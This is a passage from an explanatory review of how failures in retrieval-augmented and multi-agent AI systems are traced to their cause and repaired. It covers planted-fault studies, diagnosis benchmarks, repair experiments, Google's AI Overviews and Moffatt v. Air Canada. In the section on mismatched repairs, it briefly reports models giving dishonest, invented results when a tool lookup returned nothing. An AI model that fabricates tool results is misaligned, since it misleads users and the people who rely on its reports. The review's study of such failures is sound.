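In *TRACE*, Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026) planted faults in the material an agent relies on. They generated 60 conversations in which a user was dissatisfied. Twelve involve an outdated entry in the knowledge base and eleven a missing one, while others involve outdated instructions or faulty prompts. An LLM read each trace backwards from the reply, using the user's correction as a guide, and identified the faulty step in 72.7 percent of cases.

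A second LLM then decided whether to create a new document or update an existing one. It chose correctly in 33 percent of cases when it had only the diagnosis, and in 83 percent when it could also open the documents and prompts. The trace shows what the agent used but not what else was in the collection, so someone has to check the collection itself. These figures may be lower in real systems, because the conversations were synthetic and the agent often named the source behind a decision in its reasoning.

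### What each kind of label can establish

A human label on a natural failure records what experts think caused it. A diagnoser that matches many such labels can do part of the experts' work on realistic cases, but it may also have learned their habits, such as choosing early steps. Neither the label nor the match proves that correcting the step would have made the run succeed. To test that, someone has to correct the step and run the system again, preferably several times and alongside runs with no correction.

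When researchers plant a fault, they know for certain where it entered the run. If the same run succeeds without the fault and fails with it, and repeated runs confirm this, the fault also caused the failure. Planted faults are therefore the better test of whether a method can find a cause at all, and they revealed that the coverage rule tends to wrongly identify the first search as the cause. But researchers choose which faults to plant and where, so the results don't measure how common each cause is in practice. The results also may not carry over to natural failures, as the one-step classifier shows.

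The shop's developer could use both. They could take runs in which the assistant correctly answered "14 days", replace the laptop page in the search results with the phone page, and check whether the diagnoser identifies the search as the error. They could then test the diagnoser on real complaints whose causes they had already confirmed by making a correction and rerunning the assistant.

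## What happens when the wrong cause is repaired

A repair tests the diagnosis that led to it. If the repair took effect and the answer is still wrong, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete. If the answer is now right, the diagnosis may be correct, but the system might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, or a repair for a different cause might have worked just as well. To rule these out, a developer has to rerun the failed questions with no repair, and then with a repair for a different cause. Few published experiments include both comparisons.

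### An improved pipeline and the errors that remained

Leung and colleagues used their error counts to choose repairs for their own pipeline, which had answered 832 of 3,108 English questions wrongly. Their classifier attributed most chunking errors to breaks that separated a statement from the text it depended on, so they replaced fixed-length chunks with chunks of about the same size that followed sentence boundaries. Because the classifier attributed most retrieval and reranking errors to missing chunks, they also retrieved more chunks and passed more of them to the generator. Then they ran the pipeline and the classifier again.

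| Stage, according to the classifier | Errors before | Errors after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 | −63% |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 | −50% |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 | −53% |
| Generation | 272 | 288 | +6% |
| Total | 832 | 534 | −36% |

Generation errors rose only from 272 to 288, but their share of all errors rose from 32.7 to 53.9 percent, mainly because the other errors fell. Within generation, misinterpretations fell from 178 to 164, while cases of fabricated content rose from 34 to 53.

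The extra fabrications have at least three possible explanations. The model may have fabricated the same content before, but the classifier labelled the error differently. The classifier attributes an error to generation whenever a large enough share of the necessary chunks reached the generator, so passing on more chunks can change the label of an answer that stays wrong from "missed retrieval" to "fabricated content". The longer context may also have led the model to fabricate more. Finally, the classifier may have mislabelled some answers, since it matched the human annotators' error type in only 40.3 percent of cases.

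The rerun is good evidence that the two changes together improved the pipeline, but much weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right, because the classifier's choice of stage had matched people's in only 57.8 percent of cases. Leung and colleagues made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown. They also did not compare them with a repair aimed at the wrong stage, such as a stricter prompt for the generator. Better chunking and more chunks might help many RAG systems, regardless of the classifier's diagnosis. The fall in earlier-stage errors is also partly a result of the classifier's method, which chooses the stage by checking how many of the necessary chunks arrived.

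Tracking individual questions through the changes would be a better test. If the changes had corrected half of the 560 errors attributed to the earlier stages but only 7 percent of those attributed to generation, the labels would have predicted which errors these repairs could fix. If the changes had instead corrected about 36 percent of each group, the labels would not have helped in choosing the repair. Either pattern would produce the same fall in total errors, from 832 to 534.

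### Repairs to a team of agents

Cemri and colleagues similarly had an LLM classify the failures of ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, using MAST, their list of failure modes. They then tried two repairs. ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks was 25.0 percent before the repairs, 34.4 percent with clearer role descriptions in the prompts, and 40.6 percent with a different team structure.

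With 32 tasks, these gains amount to three and five more successes, so the difference between the two repairs could easily be due to chance. Both repairs addressed failures that the classification had found, so neither shows what repairing the wrong cause would have done. Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes like these were not enough to make such teams reliable.

### Repairs with correct and incorrect diagnoses

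*Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to making the missing comparison. It repairs failed runs of RAG agents that search several times for one answer. A small model reads the run, identifies the first faulty step and classifies the error as one of four types, and the software then applies the repair for that type. The last two columns show how often the repair produced the right answer when the diagnosis was correct and when it was wrong.

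| Error | What went wrong | Repair | Correct diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | The answer is right but not in the form the grader expects | Rewrite the answer | 41.3% | 11.1% |
| Reasoning | The evidence was sufficient, but the model drew the wrong conclusion | Reason again from the faulty step | 26.5% | 15.8% |
| Retriever | A sound query did not return the necessary text | Reword the query and fetch more documents | 17.7% | 12.2% |
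| Search | The query itself was wrong, for example because it named the wrong person | Make a new plan and search again | 16.5% | 7.2% |
| All | | | 22.1% | 10.5% |

A correct diagnosis roughly doubled the repair rate. However, a diagnosis was counted as correct only if the small model's label matched the one from Qwen3.5-Plus, the larger model whose labels it was trained on. Those labels may be wrong.

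Correct and wrong diagnoses were also not assigned at random, and a confusing run is probably harder both to diagnose and to repair. The gap appears within all four types, so the mix of types cannot explain it, but differences in difficulty within each type might.

A wrong diagnosis seems to have helped about as much as no diagnosis. When Jiao and colleagues discarded the failed run and started again, 7 to 17 percent of the answers were correct, depending on the model and the agent's design. One reason may be that the repairs overlap. If the small model mistakes a search error for a retriever error, the software still fetches more documents, which may contain the missing fact.

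Jiao and colleagues also tested their system with parts of the diagnosis removed, which is a fairer comparison because every version received the same failed runs. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, the full system raised accuracy by 11.4 percentage points. The gain fell to 6.3 points when the system used one generic repair for every type of error, and to 8.6 points when it chose the repair by type but applied it from the start of the run. These results support both identifying the type of error and finding the step where it occurred. They do not measure the harm from a wrong diagnosis, because a generic repair is different from a repair meant for another type of error.

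*AgentDebug* describes a similar system for agents, which finds the root error and gives the agent feedback on it. The feedback raised task success by a relative 26 percent across three benchmarks, which would take a success rate of 40 percent to about 50 percent. The figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from naming the right error.

### An imperfect diagnosis that helped anyway

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared diagnoses from different sources for failed runs by agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Such an agent may choose the wrong chart type early on, a mistake that becomes visible only in the finished file. For each of 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the researchers returned the computer to its state just before the suspected error and let the agent continue.

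| What the agent received | Runs that then succeeded |
|---|---|
| Only the history of the run | 20 (13.9%) |
| Its own diagnosis | 22 (15.3%) |
| An automatic debugger's diagnosis | 41 (28.5%) |
| A human diagnosis | 46 (31.9%) |

The agent's own diagnosis hardly helped, but the automatic debugger's helped almost as much as the human one. This is surprising because the debugger named the same step as the human annotators in only 25 to 29 percent of these runs, depending on the model it used, and matched both the step and the detailed error type in only 15 to 19 percent.

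Perhaps a diagnosis can be slightly wrong and still be useful. The debugger was within two steps of the human label in 45 to 48 percent of the runs. Some failures may also have several repairs, and the annotators recorded only one. A less favourable explanation is that the summary and advice that came with the diagnosis helped the agent, whether or not the diagnosis was right.

Zhang and colleagues warn that this is not a well-controlled comparison of diagnoses. The prompts had different formats, and the run with the automatic diagnosis restarted from the step the debugger identified, while the others restarted from the human-labelled step. In a second, more controlled test, the success rates were 12.5 percent without a diagnosis, 21.5 percent with the automatic one and 29.2 percent with the human one. The gap between the automatic and human diagnoses was wider than in the first test, which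 suggests that the quality of the diagnosis matters. Giving some agents a deliberately wrong diagnosis in the same format would have tested this more directly.

### A wrong diagnosis that made things worse

An agent that has gone wrong can sometimes do better by abandoning the run and starting again, but it is hard to know when to do so. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM judge's diagnosis helps with this decision.

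They used 47 failed runs of a coding agent on real software repairs. Let hₜ be the history of a run up to step t. Its value, V(hₜ), is the probability that the agent will succeed if it continues from there with its remaining steps. The drop at step t is

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

If the agent had a 60 percent chance of success before a step and a 20 percent chance after it, the drop is 40 percentage points. To estimate these chances, the researchers restored the software to its state at various points and let the agent continue from there, an average of 331 times per failed run. They also had four LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol, name the first mistake in each run.

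For 66 percent of the 162 labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the step the judge had named. The judge's step came before the largest drop in that chance for 67 labels, came after the run was almost certainly lost for 43, and matched the largest drop for only seven.

The researchers then compared two rules for when to start over. A new attempt has only the remaining steps to work with, so starting over helps only when it is clearly more likely to succeed than continuing. Starting over at the first point where measurements showed this advantage raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57. Starting over where a judge had placed the first mistake lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08. This is likely because some of the judge's labels led the agent to abandon runs that could still have succeeded, while others came too late to leave enough steps for a new attempt.

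This is the clearest measurement of harm from a misplaced diagnosis, but it does not show that the judges' labels were all wrong. A step's value depends on what this agent usually does. If the agent makes the same mistake in almost every attempt, making it again hardly changes its chance of success, even though correcting it would help a lot. Abandoning a run is also a different repair from correcting one step. Few developers could afford hundreds of extra runs to diagnose one failure.

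### Why one repair may not settle the cause

A correct diagnosis can look wrong if the system cannot carry out the repair. In one run described by Ma and colleagues, a team of agents had to find a paper linked at the bottom of a web article. The orchestrator never got beyond planning, so the researchers told WebSurfer, the agent that uses the browser, to go straight to the end of the page. WebSurfer had no tool for doing that, so the run failed again.

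The researchers then gave WebSurfer a tool for scrolling to the bottom of a page and improved how it handled PDF files. After these changes, edits to the orchestrator's plan or instructions solved this case and two others that had been inconclusive. A developer who had changed only the plan might have wrongly concluded that it was not at fault.

Repairing an error where it becomes visible often works poorly. Ma and colleagues also tried having a model criticize and revise the final answer, and giving the agents a critique and one more round of work. Neither method corrected any of 26 failed runs. Editing suspected faulty steps led to success in 17.6 percent of attempts, but this method had an advantage because the researchers tried several edits per run and repeated each three times. *CausalFlow* (2026) also reports repairing many failed runs by changing individual steps and rerunning what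 followed.

A broad repair has the opposite problem, because it can succeed without identifying the cause. When Pothuru and colleagues repeated the first search and everything after it, the answer often came out right even though they had planted the fault in the second search. In history (b), where the search returned the page on phones, the shop's developer could get the right answer of 14 days by forcing a lookup in the policy database. The developer might then conclude that a missing lookup had caused the error and leave the search as it was. If the database covered only return periods, a customer who asked whether the charger must be in the box might still get an answer about phones.

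### Four mismatched repairs

The evidence of harm is strongest for telling a model to trust its documents when they are outdated. A developer who thinks the model made up the old answer would naturally try this. In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, such an instruction roughly doubled the share of right answers that became wrong when two small models were given an outdated medical document. The instruction helps when the documents are current, so it could fix the error in history (a), where the model ignored the new laptop page. In history (c), it would only make the model more likely to repeat the old policy.

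The evidence against adding retrieval to fix a misreading is weaker. In the rerun by Leung and colleagues, the generator received more chunks, but misinterpretations fell only slightly. This suggests that more text does little to help a model that misreads what it already has, although the classifier's errors make the exact change uncertain. Adding the wrong text can also do harm. When Hu and colleagues added outdated pages to the right ones, one model's accuracy fell by about six percentage points. Extra context can also make some models less likely to decline a question. None of these studies measured how often a developer who misdiagnoses a misreading makes the system worse.

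The third mismatch is tightening the prompt against invention when a lookup never ran. A prompt can stop the model from inventing a result, but it can't supply the missing one. Sethi and colleagues nearly eliminated dishonest responses by adding one sentence to the prompt, but their tool never returned the value the model needed, so the model could at best refuse honestly. In history (e), the same change might lead the assistant to say that it can't check the policy. That is better than answering "30 days", but the customer still doesn't learn the return period.

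In the case Ye and Lin described, a software setting had prevented the model from opening any datasheets, and an instruction to be accurate would not have removed that setting. The harm from repairing the wrong cause is mostly argued rather than measured, since these experiments did not compare a stricter prompt with a restored lookup on the same failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) gives a related example of two faults with the same result. If a file is missing at the end of a task, the agent may have skipped the export step, or it may have tried to write the file and failed. A reminder to export the file could correct only the first fault.

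The last mismatch is replacing the model when the prompt was at fault. In Pu and colleagues' experiment with shortened instructions, the five models succeeded on 39 to 47 percent of the tasks when details were missing, so switching models would have gained at most 8 percentage points. Allowing the models to ask for the missing details raised their success by 21 to 32 points. The researchers deliberately chose many tasks in which the missing detail was essential, so the difference would probably be smaller in ordinary use.

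A new model can also introduce new errors. In tests by Yang and colleagues, updating a model was more likely to make it worse at meeting requirements that the prompt left unstated than those it stated. A developer who changes the model may therefore lose behaviour that the old one happened to supply, while the fault in the prompt remains. The reverse mistake is to add requirements to the prompt when the model is ignoring one that is already clear, which may make it follow each requirement less reliably.

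Developers can also choose the wrong repair in other ways, for example by retraining a model to fix errors caused by outdated data. Pesaranghader and Li argue that this is the wrong repair, but they do not test it against the alternative.

### Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, became known for absurd advice, such as to eat rocks or to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the errors in a company post, *AI Overviews: About Last Week* (2024).

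According to Reid, AI Overviews generally did not make things up as other products based on language models might. When they were wrong, it was usually because the system had misread the query or a nuance of language on a web page, or because few good sources were available. For example, hardly anyone had seriously asked how many rocks to eat, and there was little serious material on the question. A geological software company had republished a satirical article about it on its website, and the overview appeared to link to that site. Reid attributed some of the other bad advice to posts on discussion forums.

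Google's repairs matched this diagnosis. The company improved its detection of nonsensical queries, limited the use of satire and humour, and relied less on user-written content where it could mislead. If Google had treated the advice about rocks as fabrication and instructed the model to follow its sources more closely, the model might have reproduced the joke more closely too. This is an inference, because Google did not publish a comparison of the two repairs.

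Google had access to the logs, so it was in a good position to know what had happened. It also had an interest in the answer, because blaming strange questions and poor web pages was less damaging than saying its model invented facts. Outsiders could check that the satirical article existed, but not Google's claim about what usually caused the errors.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a civil tribunal decision from British Columbia, Canada, gives even less information about the cause. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date, even if they had already travelled. The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow requests after travel. Moffatt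 bought tickets and applied for the reduction afterwards, without success.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website.

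The decision does not establish that the chatbot hallucinated, although people often cite the case as an example of hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision does not specify whether the chatbot used a language model. The chatbot might have invented the rule, repeated an outdated policy or displayed a wrong answer that an employee had written. The tribunal did not need to choose between these explanations, because the airline was responsible for the information on its website.

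Air Canada would have needed to know which of three causes produced the wrong answer in order to prevent the next one. If the system invented a rule, its replies need to be checked against the policy page. If it used an outdated policy, the old text needs to be removed, and if the reply was badly written, an editor needs to revise it. The airline had little reason to disclose the cause in the proceedings, since disclosing any of the three would have meant admitting that its own system was at fault.
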